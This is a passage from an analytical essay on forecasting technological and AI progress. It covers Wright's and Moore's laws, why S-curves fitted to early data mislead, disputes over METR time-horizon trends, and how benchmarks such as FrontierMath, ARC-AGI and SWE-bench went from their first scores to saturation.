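Forecasting with Wright's law in practice also requires forecasting production. Lafond and colleagues removed this disadvantage by using the actual production figures for the forecast period. They used 51 of the 53 technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production hadn't grown.

Even with this help, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law. Its advantage appeared mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. The two laws' errors were usually similar in direction and size.

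Lafond and colleagues attribute this to the smooth growth of cumulative production. A bad year for sales has a large effect on annual output but a small one on the total ever made. If output grows by about 10% a year with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, growth in the cumulative total varies by only about 2 points. Knowing the cumulative total therefore adds little to knowing the date. Wright's law would add more if production growth had been erratic, because the data would then separate the effect of experience on cost from the effect of time.

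War production comes closer to an experiment. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of the Second World War which found that stimulating demand did lower prices, as Wright's law implies, but that a simple exponential trend had roughly the same predictive power. Lafond and colleagues cite evidence against Wright's law from fields where costs kept falling exponentially although experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially. It is still unclear which law to use after growth slows, when the choice would matter most.

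### Models against experts

In practice, the alternative to using these laws is usually to ask people for forecasts. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, collected earlier expert forecasts for six energy technologies, made their own with versions of Moore's and Wright's laws using data from various past years, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the climate research centre CMCC, the models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies.

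Both the models and the experts underestimated progress in almost every case. Meng and colleagues suggest that policy and market changes across the energy sector sped up progress beyond what past data implied. Those changes affected all six technologies, so the result is closer to one test than to six independent ones. The forecasts extended at most ten years ahead. The researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

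*Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts that together put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024, 26 years early. The paper recommends Wright's law instead and projects a price of $27 for 2050, based on a 28% fall in price per doubling of production and past production growth of 60% a year. But a fall from $100 to $27 takes only four doublings, while 26 more years of 60% growth would bring nearly eighteen and cut the price to about 30 cents. The $27 projection must therefore assume that production growth slows drastically, and the date at which packs reach any given price depends heavily on when that slowdown happens.

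Experts may be more useful when asked to rate a technology's characteristics rather than its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. The researchers then assign the technology the learning rates of similar ones. When they applied the method to solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83 to 100% of the projected cost range overlapped with actual costs. The method could help with technologies too young to have a trend, though three well-known cases are a small test.

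### When the trend changes

Baumgärtner and Farmer, who regard Moore's and Wright's laws as the best statistical methods so far, report that actual renewable costs have typically fallen within the 95% ranges of past forecasts made with the Farmer and Lafond method. They also show that a steady overall trend can hide parts that aren't improving. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper per year, but the average cost of everything else needed to build a wind farm, such as installation and permits, hasn't fallen. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more slowly. If both patterns continue, wind electricity will approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. In solar, the cost of panels and the other costs have both fallen by about 12% a year, so there is no sign of a floor.

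Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth in deployment has to slow before then. Under Moore's law, solar electricity would cost $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, compared with $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible slower deployment. At the 12% annual fall in solar equipment costs, that difference is equivalent to a delay of three to five years in reaching a given cost.

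Rates can also jump upwards. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of putting payload into orbit follows Wright's law closely over the whole space age, but that costs have fallen faster per doubling since about 2010. A forecaster who fitted the curve to data from before this structural break would have underestimated how fast launch costs would fall.

Farmer and Lafond argue that breaks like this are not common or large enough to ruin the forecasts, since their hindcasts include several. But their data may underrepresent such breaks. Many of the series are for chemicals and come from a single book published in 1972, so they stop just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the cost of many of those chemicals' raw materials. J. Doyne Farmer is also an author of four of the studies described here, and the three large hindcasts draw mostly on one database, so their agreement is weaker evidence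 than agreement between independent teams with separate data would be.

### What carries over to AI

These tests cover technologies that succeeded. Farmer and Lafond selected technologies that were improving, judging by each one's whole record, which a forecaster in its early years would not have had. Among the 13 they left out is American nuclear power, whose cost rose by 0.13 a year in log terms. William Nordhaus, in Scientific American's *Moore's law found to apply beyond transistors*, warns that the laws work almost by definition only for technologies that survive, and so can't predict the course of very young ones. This matters less for technologies that merely stood still. Cane sugar, which Farmer and Lafond excluded, was one of the easiest to forecast in the earlier test by Nagy and colleagues. Early progress that later stalls or reverses is a greater danger, and a sample chosen for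 its eventual success will contain too few such cases.

Because benchmark scores have a ceiling, the laws are easier to apply in AI to quantities such as the price of running a model that reaches a fixed score, or the capability trends that forecasters fit across many benchmarks. The wind example still has a counterpart in benchmark scores. If models quickly master a benchmark's text questions but make no progress on those with diagrams, the overall score will rise steadily at first and then stall when it equals the percentage of questions that are text.

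AI companies release models so often that a benchmark may have dozens of scores after two years, but the extra scores don't improve the estimated rate of progress. In a random walk with drift, that estimate depends only on the first and last scores, so the ones in between improve only the estimate of K. A forecast from two years of monthly scores therefore still belongs in the two-year column of the table above, where the error in the date is nearly as long as the wait.

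Wright's law also needs a measure of experience, and AI has no obvious equivalent of units produced. Two candidates are research effort and the computing power used in training. Suppose the cost of reaching a given score halves every year, while cumulative computing grows fourfold a year and cumulative research effort grows by half. Wright's law fits the past equally well with either measure, using an exponent of w = 0.5 for computing or w = 1.7 for effort. If computing growth then slows to a doubling each year while effort growth stays the same, the computing version forecasts that cost will fall by 29% a year, and the effort version still forecasts 50%.

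Using Wright's law also requires deciding whose experience counts. *The structure of technological learning* found that different defensible assumptions about how experience spreads between variants and regions gave materially different cost projections for hydrogen electrolysers, even with the same learning rate. For AI, forecasters would have to decide whether one company's training runs help its competitors, which depends on how much the company publishes and how much others can copy. Experience gained before the record begins also matters. Lafond and colleagues had to estimate it for every product, and for slow-growing products the estimate greatly changed w. A new benchmark has the same problem, since researchers had been training models for years before anyone wrote its questions.

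Research agendas are harder still to forecast, because both laws need a unit that stays the same. A kilowatt-hour is the same today as it was in 1980. Farmer and Lafond point out that a television isn't, and a solved research problem is even less standard. Baumgärtner (2025), in *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, considers statistical models well suited to clearly defined quantities with plenty of historical data and poorly suited to anything else. An alignment programme that has solved three of its 20 listed problems has neither a constant unit nor a long record, so the error formula can't give a range for its finishing date.

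## Why do S-curves fitted to early data miss?

Neither Moore's law nor Wright's law has a ceiling, so neither can describe a benchmark score all the way to 100%. An S-curve (or sigmoid) can, and it has only a few parameters, so forecasters often fit one to the scores so far and read off a finishing date. The curve usually fits those scores very well. However, *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) argues that the forecast tends to be poor unless the data already extend beyond the inflection point, where growth starts to slow.

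The logistic curve is the solution of

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

where y is the score, y′ is how fast it is rising, k is the early growth rate and L is the ceiling. Without the bracket, this would be plain exponential growth. The bracket is the damping term. It is close to 1 while the score is far below the ceiling, falls to one half when the score is halfway up, and reaches zero at the ceiling. The score rises fastest at L/2, so that is the inflection point. A third number, such as the date of the inflection point, fixes the curve's position in time.

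Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate:

y′/y = k − (k/L)y.

On a graph of growth rate against score, this is a straight line that starts at k and reaches zero at L. Suppose the scores so far lie between 1% and 5% of the ceiling. The growth rate has then fallen only from 0.99k to 0.95k. These values are all close to k, so k is easy to estimate. But to find the ceiling, the forecaster has to measure that slight fall and then extend the line by more than twenty times the range of scores observed. A little noise in the scores can hide the fall or make it look like a rise.

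Data from after the inflection point are sensitive to the ceiling L but hardly to the growth rate k, while the reverse is true of early data. Sandberg and colleagues cite an analysis of a biological growth model that found this pattern.

### Curves that match until halfway

Without any noise, three exact scores would be enough to determine a logistic curve, but only if the forecaster already knew that the curve was logistic. Sandberg and colleagues show what can happen otherwise by replacing the damping term with

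min(1, 2 − 2y/L).

This equals 1 until the score reaches half the ceiling (L/2), then falls linearly to zero, so growth is purely exponential up to L/2. Two such curves with the same starting score and growth rate, but ceilings of 20% and 100%, are identical until the score reaches 10%. A forecaster who has only scores below 10%, however many and however precise, can't determine which curve the benchmark is on or when its inflection point will come.

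Such an abrupt change is artificial, but ordinary processes can behave similarly. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics, each in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. The groups' immunity and incubation periods differed between the two simulations, yet the case counts matched for 18 days before diverging sharply. Sales of new products are similarly hard to forecast if the first buyers are unlike the later ones, because sales to enthusiasts don't show how many other people will buy. The questions that models solve first on a benchmark may also be unrepresentative of the rest.

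Fitting a logistic curve to early data still produces an estimate of the ceiling, but that estimate comes mostly from the choice of curve. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

### Low ceilings and early inflection points

Fits to early data also tend to put the inflection point too early and the ceiling too low. In another simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues refitted a logistic curve as new cases came in. Until the real inflection point arrived, the fitted inflection point stayed close to the date of each forecast. Early estimates of the ceiling therefore tend to be about twice the current level, because a logistic curve's inflection point is always at half its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping is strong from the start.

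Forecasts of peak oil, the date when oil production starts to decline, have gone wrong in this way for decades. Total extraction should follow an S-curve because the supply is finite, and production peaks at the inflection point. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak around 1970. It did, though shale oil later raised production again. He also predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, but it kept growing, even as later forecasters repeatedly announced that the peak was close.

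COVID-19 forecasts failed faster. Sandberg and colleagues describe a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that predicted a late-October peak and a worldwide total of 14.12 million infections. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. New waves and policy changes partly explain the error, and a curve fitted to the first wave could not have included them.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog post, adds official forecasts of solar installation and birth rates, which kept predicting that a steady trend was about to level off. These examples are a collection of notable failures, so they don't show how often S-curve forecasts fail. For someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend, the post recommends assuming that it will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has run for a years, the chance that it ends within the next b years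 is then

b ÷ (a + b).

For AI progress since 2019, this gives a 2 in 9 chance, or 22%, that the trend ends within two years. Starting the count in 2017 lowers it to 18%. The rule is crude, but unlike an early logistic fit, it doesn't place the likely turning point at the present.

### How much of the curve is enough?

Theodore Modis, who has fitted many thousands of S-curves, thinks they make useful forecasts if the forecaster states the likely error. To measure that error, he and Alain Debecker made about 35,000 fits to simulated data, varying the noise and how much of the curve the data covered. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports that when the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling was under 20%, at a confidence level of 90%. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis,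 2007) gives the confidence level for the same result as 95%.

This is close to a best case, because the simulated data came from the same type of S-curve that was fitted. Even so, a 20% error is large for a benchmark. If the true ceiling is 100% and the fitted one is 80%, the forecast will be that models never reach 90%.

Forecasters also can't easily tell when the result applies, because they have to know the ceiling to know whether the data cover half of the curve. Modis's later article refers to half of the *fitted* curve, but if early fits put the ceiling at about twice the current level, the data will seem to cover half of the curve even when they cover only a tenth. In his section of *Forecasting* (2020), a large review by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, Modis mentions the stricter view that no estimate of the ceiling is trustworthy before the midpoint.

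Modis warns that, whatever program the forecaster uses, the fitted S-curve flattens as early and at as low a ceiling as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. He recommends trying several fits that weight the data points differently and keeping the one with the highest ceiling, within reason. This is usually a fit that emphasises recent data.

Even with this correction, Modis's forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He replies to his critics that this was within the expected error and that he had been unlucky. He may be right, but the bias would also produce a low forecast, and one forecast isn't enough to tell bias from bad luck.

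He also offers a more general defence, that logistic growth is a natural law that applies when something multiplies while competing for a limited resource. A forecast then holds as long as circumstances stay "natural", by which he means that the only kinds of events that occur are those already in the historical data. For example, a rival's powerful new product doesn't invalidate a sales forecast if rivals launched such products before. This condition is sensible, but it also makes failed forecasts easy to excuse, because someone can nearly always point to an event that was new.

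Benchmarks only partly meet Modis's conditions, because scores have an upper limit but solved questions don't produce more solved questions. A logistic curve over time would instead require something like steadily rising model ability and a suitable spread of question difficulty, and neither is guaranteed.

### A premature ceiling for AI time horizons

Some measures of AI have no obvious ceiling. One is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that time horizons on software tasks were growing exponentially, doubling about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) challenged this finding. It fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025,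 and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so this fit implies a ceiling of twice the June 2025 level. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the implied ceiling was under five hours.

The logistic curve fitted the past data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. However, Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise this error, while METR minimised the error in the logarithm of the time horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

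According to Astral Codex Ten, the next model released after the analysis did not follow the curve. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR would not have needed this warning if time horizons had levelled off below five hours.

Ge and colleagues made a better argument with their second model, which multiplies one S-curve for an AI model's basic abilities by another for reasoning. Overlapping S-curves can look exponential as long as new ones keep starting, so a long exponential trend may depend on further breakthroughs. The second model put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026 and predicted a plateau soon afterwards, but the two fitted curves can't show whether or when a third will start.

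METR says it avoids fitting logistic curves (S-curves) because small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. A reanalysis of its data, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, supports this by comparing four growth curves that fit the past about equally well. Models reach a time horizon of one month in September 2028 on average under exponential growth, in November 2027 under one kind of accelerating growth, and almost never under an S-curve.

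The way progress is measured can also distort a trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI models as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. Someone fitting a curve could mistake the slower growth after 30 minutes for a slowdown in AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential overall, and their data run to May 2026, eleven months after the inflection point that Ge and colleagues had fitted.

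### With a known ceiling

A benchmark's maximum score removes the hardest parameter to estimate. If the ceiling is 100% and the curve is logistic, progress is a straight line in log-odds, and two scores determine it. Suppose that the best score goes from 5% to 10% in a year. The log-odds rise from −2.94 to −2.20, or by 0.75. A score of 90% has log-odds of +2.20, so the remaining wait is

(2.20 + 2.20) ÷ 0.75 = 5.9 years.

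If the second score had been 9%, the estimate would be 7.2 years, and if it had been 11%, 5.0 years. On a benchmark with 300 questions, a difference of six correct answers therefore changes the estimate by 2.2 years.

This sensitivity shrinks as scores rise. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb, from a paper on COVID-19, that forecasts become reliable once the level passes a third of the ceiling. Suppose a score has taken three years to rise from 5% to 33%. A logistic curve fitted to those scores takes another 3.9 years to reach 90%. If the latest score were one point higher or lower, the forecast would change only to 3.8 or 4.0 years.

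But the COVID-19 paper had itself badly underestimated the ceilings, so Sandberg and colleagues would consider trusting the rule only when the ceiling is known independently. Even then, they add, the forecaster may need to know whether the curve is symmetric. The second half of a logistic curve mirrors the first. A Gompertz curve, another common S-curve, has its inflection point at about 37% of the ceiling and then levels off slowly. The curve from earlier that is exponential until halfway does the opposite and finishes quickly. All three can pass through the same two scores and have the same ceiling of 100%, but they give very different waits for 90%:

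| Curve | Years left after going from 5% to 10% in one year | Years left after going from 5% to 33% in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential until halfway | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Logistic | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Gompertz | 11.7 | 7.1 |

The scores in between are of limited help in telling the S-curves apart. Two years into the three-year record, the curves are at 17.6%, 18.9% and 21.3%. The gaps between them are about the same size as the sampling error of a 19% score on 300 questions, which is 2.3 points. Once scores reach a third of the ceiling, the forecast is therefore robust to a few lucky answers, but not to choosing the wrong S-curve.

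A noise ceiling below 100% also lengthens the predicted wait. With a ceiling of 93%, the forecast from a logistic curve fitted to scores of 5% and 10% rises from 5.9 years to 7.3.

Sandberg and colleagues also tested whether it helps to know the growth rate instead of the ceiling. They took five noisy points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, the last at about 27% of the ceiling, and repeated the exercise 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they had to estimate the growth rate as well, and 1.04 when they knew it. This is weak evidence that knowing the growth rate helps, because they started by assuming that any ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely. The middle of that range is the true ceiling, so ignoring the data would have given an average of 1.00.

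### Growth curves fitted to benchmark scores

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to the frontier scores on each of five well-known benchmarks, using models released up to December 2025. For each benchmark, it chose the fit with the lowest AIC, a measure that falls with closer agreement with the data and rises with extra parameters.

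| Benchmark | What it tests | Frontier scores | Chosen curve | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 7 | Logistic | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 8 | Logistic | 92% |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 10 | Gompertz | 104% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 10 | Straight line | none |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 9 | Straight line | none |

The S-curves had four parameters each, so the seven MMLU scores left only three degrees of freedom to check the fit. The AICs on MMLU were also close, at 25.9 for the logistic curve, 26.1 for the Gompertz curve and 27.0 for the straight line, and analysts usually treat differences of less than about 2 as negligible. On GPQA Diamond the straight line did much worse, but the AICs of the two S-curves differed by only 0.1. Krakauer, whose main subject is how scores on different benchmarks correlate, warns that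 such small samples make statistical conclusions provisional.

The MMLU ceiling of 94% is plausible, since errors in the answer key imply a noise ceiling of about 93%. But by the end of Krakauer's data, scores were visibly levelling off near the ceiling, so the fit doesn't show that anyone could have found the ceiling from the early scores. The 92% ceiling for GPQA Diamond is riskier to use, because it is based on eight data points and, taken literally, implies that no model will ever score 95%.

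The fitted ceiling of 104% for HumanEval is impossible. Krakauer takes this to mean that the benchmark had not yet saturated. The fitting procedure evidently allowed ceilings above 100%, and the straight lines for GSM8K and MATH would eventually pass 100% too. To forecast a finishing date, it would be better to fix the ceiling in advance, at 100% or at the noise ceiling if someone has measured it, and use the few available scores to estimate the rest of the curve.

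## How have benchmarks gone from first scores to saturation?

With the ceiling fixed, a forecast depends on how fast scores climb, and earlier benchmarks are the best guide to that. The table lists frontier scores on twelve of them.

| Benchmark | What it tests | First score | In between | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Naming the object in a photo, with five guesses | 72%, 2010 | 85%, 2012; 96%, 2015 | 98%, 2017 |
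| SuperGLUE | Understanding short texts | 71%, May 2019 | 89%, Oct 2019 | 91%, Oct 2022 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 43.9%, Sept 2020 | 86.4%, March 2023 | 88–93%, since 2024 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 6.9%, March 2021 | 50.3%, June 2022 | 97.9%, Jan 2025 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 39%, Nov 2023 | 50%, March 2024; 88%, Dec 2024 | 94%, Feb 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Visual puzzles | 20%, June 2020 | 33%, June 2024; 88%, Dec 2024 | 96%, Feb 2026 |
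| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder visual puzzles | 3%, May 2025 | 54%, Dec 2025 | 95.8%, Nov 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Games with unstated rules | under 1%, March 2026 | 62.7%, Sept 2026 | 70.3%, Nov 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 33%, Aug 2024 | 74.9%, Aug 2025 | 80.9%, late 2025 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 6.3%, July 2025 | 19%, Nov 2025; 38%, March 2026 | 97.6%, Sept 2026 |
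| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 8%, Jan 2025 | 44.7%, April 2026 | 74.2%, Nov 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | 2.5%, Oct 2025 | 21%, Sept 2026 | 41.3%, Nov 2026 |

Most of the first scores are the best results in the papers or contests that introduced the benchmarks. The MMLU scores come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. For the older benchmarks, the last column gives a score from around when companies stopped competing on them. Anthropic reported the latest scores on Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index, both for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The latest ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 scores are for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs those benchmarks, verified the scores, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *Astra 6.2's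 Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

Among the benchmarks that reached 90% in this table, FrontierMath Tier 4 took at most 14 months and ARC-AGI-1 took about six years.

### What changed besides the models

Some of the rises in the table partly reflect changes in how people ran the tests, most clearly on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with the standard setup, in which it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which preserves its earlier reasoning between moves. By November the two scores were 70.3% and 100%. A forecast of when models would reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3 has to name the setup, because the same forecast could be right for one and wrong for the other.

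The first score on Humanity's Last Exam is for a model without tools, and the latest is for a model that could use them. Sources also differ on the starting score. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% in the paper that introduced the test, while Lee gives 13.4% as the best score at release, from a model that OpenAI launched at about the same time.

FrontierMath Tier 4 has the fullest record. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives a best score of 6.3% in July 2025, or three of the 48 problems that Epoch AI then kept private for testing. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six that October, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 19% in November. The best score rose to 31% in January 2026, according to *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026), and to 38% in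 March, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98%. The private set had 41 problems by then, so this was 40 correct answers, or 97.6%. Days later, the Chinese outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that the model had solved the last problem and that Epoch AI considered Tier 4 saturated.

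The test changed several times. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the limit on text per problem tenfold because more and more models were reaching it. In January 2026 it fixed errors in two problems and adjusted earlier scores. In June it removed seven problems and corrected twelve. But the June revision can't explain most of the final jump. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 problems in March. Even if it had failed all seven removed problems and would have solved all twelve corrected ones, it would have scored 30 out of 41, or 73%, on the new set.

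The flawed problems had also made models look further from saturation than they were. If no model could have scored on the 19 problems that Epoch AI later removed or corrected, the highest possible score in March was about 60%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was more than three-fifths of that.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. That doesn't seem to have happened in March, when GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Epoch AI says the difference was not statistically significant.

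### Five benchmarks that started below 10%

If the first score predicted how long a benchmark would last, benchmarks with similar first scores should reach saturation after similar times. Five of the twelve benchmarks had first scores between 2% and 8%. Their progress is easiest to compare in log-odds. The last column of the next table counts only progress up to roughly the halfway point.

| Benchmark | First score | Latest score | Months between | Log-odds gained per year | Up to 38–54% only |
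|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.3% | 97.6% | 14 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% | 95.8% | 18 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 41.3% | 13 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% | 74.2% | 22 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| MATH | 6.9% | 97.9% | 46 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The fastest pace, on FrontierMath Tier 4, was more than three times the slowest, on MATH. Going from 5% to 90%, a gain of 5.1 in log-odds, would take 11 months at the FrontierMath Tier 4 pace and three years at the MATH pace. The two benchmarks with the highest first scores were the two slowest. Five cases are too few to conclude that a high first score predicts slower progress, but they give no evidence that it predicts faster progress.

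Some of the difference arises because log-odds magnify small differences in score near the ceiling. GPT-6 Astra missed one problem on Tier 4. If it had missed two, the pace would have been 4.9 instead of 5.5, and if it had missed none, the pace would have been infinite. The first score also affects the pace, and using a rounded value of 5% gives 5.7. Tier 4 has so few problems that sampling error alone makes its pace uncertain by about 1.0 a year.

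Measuring pace only up to the halfway point avoids most of the problems near the ceiling. It also changes how the benchmarks rank: ARC-AGI-2 becomes the fastest by a wide margin, and FrontierMath Tier 4 drops to almost the same pace as the Remote Labor Index. A forecaster comparing those two at around 40% would have had little reason to expect Tier 4 to be almost finished six months later. Tier 4 gained 4.2 in log-odds between March and September 2026, nearly twice as much as in the previous eight months.

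Scores on MATH rose slowly partly because the benchmark is older, and most of its record predates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2 came out within a few months of each other, and their paces differ by more than a factor of two. Wrong answer keys may account for a little of this difference. If the noise ceiling of Humanity's Last Exam were 85%, for example, its pace relative to that ceiling would be 2.3 instead of 1.9.

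The spread of difficulty among a benchmark's questions probably matters more. When the questions are all about equally hard, a modest improvement in models can raise the score from near zero to near the top. When they range from fairly easy to extremely hard, the same improvement lets models solve only a few more. A first score of 5% doesn't show how much harder the remaining questions are.

### Extending the first two scores to 90%

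Two scores give a rate of progress, so they should give a better forecast than one. A small hindcast tests this on four benchmarks. The table shows the results of extending each benchmark's first two scores with known dates to 90%, once in a straight line and once in log-odds.

| Benchmark | First two scores | 90% by straight line | 90% by log-odds | Models reached 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.3%, July 2025; 12.5%, Oct 2025 | Nov 2028 | Feb 2027 | by Sept 2026 |
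| MATH | 6.9%, March 2021; 50.3%, June 2022 | Aug 2023 | July 2023 | May–Sept 2024 |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8%, Nov 2023; 50.4%, March 2024 | May 2025 | Sept 2025 | Nov 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 20%, June 2020; 33%, June 2024 | late 2041 | mid-2041 | Dec 2025 |

MATH has a range because a specialised version of Google's Gemini passed 90% in May 2024 by choosing among 256 attempts at each problem, while OpenAI's o1 passed 90% that September with a single attempt at each.

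Log-odds gave the better date for Tier 4 and GPQA Diamond, and the two methods did about equally badly on the others. Even the log-odds forecasts ranged from about half the real wait (MATH) to eleven times the real wait (ARC-AGI-1). Because the errors went in both directions, a forecaster couldn't have corrected them by always adding time or always subtracting it.

The Tier 4 forecast was sensitive to individual problems. GPT-5 Pro beat its closest rival by one problem in October 2025. One more solved problem would have moved the log-odds forecast to November 2026, and one fewer to September 2027. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice, and it solved six problems each time, but not the same six. Using Gemini 3 Pro's 19% from November instead of the October score also moves the forecast to November 2026, about two months after the real date.

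The good result for GPQA Diamond may be partly luck. Its questions are four-option multiple choice, so guessing scores 25%, and a curve that starts at zero has the wrong shape. Measuring only the part of the score above 25% is more defensible, but it moves the log-odds forecast from September 2025, two months too early, to March 2025, eight months too early.

### A long stall and some slow finishes

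ARC-AGI-1 did the most damage to the forecasts. It consists of small coloured grids in which the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid into another, from a few examples. François Chollet published it in 2019 as a test that memorised knowledge wouldn't help with. The scores of 20% and 33% came from programs that people had written for contests. General-purpose language models did far worse, going from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. The linear rule turns those four years into

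4 ÷ 0.05 = 80 years in total,

with a finish in 2100. In December 2024, about seven months after the release of GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% when it could use 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize tested o3 on a different set of puzzles from the one used in the contests, and without the contests' tight limits on computing, but a difference in test conditions can't account for going from 5% to 76%.

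The years of low scores were therefore a poor guide to later progress. In their slides for the study of 60 benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI-1 as an example of stagnation that ended with a breakthrough, in this case reasoning models. Ott and colleagues (2022) found similar jumps in earlier results. For *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, they collected results on 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. They found that a large fraction quickly approached saturation, but that progress on many tasks came in unforeseen bursts. On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads the organization's benchmarking team, counts three recent bursts, around GPT-4, the first reasoning models and the coding agents of the past year or so. He points out that GPQA Diamond rose sharply with the second burst but still took about another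 year to saturate.

Progress can also stall near the top. The best SuperGLUE score rose from 71% to 89% in the first five months. At that rate it would have reached 90% about a week later, but it took 15 months. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33% to 49% between August and October 2024. Extending those two scores in a straight line gives 90% in March 2025, or in May 2025 if the line is drawn in log-odds. At the end of 2025 the best score was still 81%.

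OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that slowdown. Each of the 500 problems is a bug that was reported in a public software project and later fixed. The model reads the report and the code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI had already paid engineers to filter out bad problems when it created the benchmark in 2024. For the new audit, it took 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required a particular function name that the report never mentioned, so they rejected correct fixes. Others checked for features that weren't in the report.

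This comes to 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of them were solvable, the noise ceiling would be about 84%, only about 3 points above the score of 80.9%.

However, models could pass some of the flawed problems by remembering the answers. The projects are public, and OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the report for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an unstated parameter, `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning referred to the release in which the project had introduced it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 6-point rise in the frontier score from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory could explain a lot of that rise, though perhaps not all of it, because earlier models may have solved some of those tasks too.

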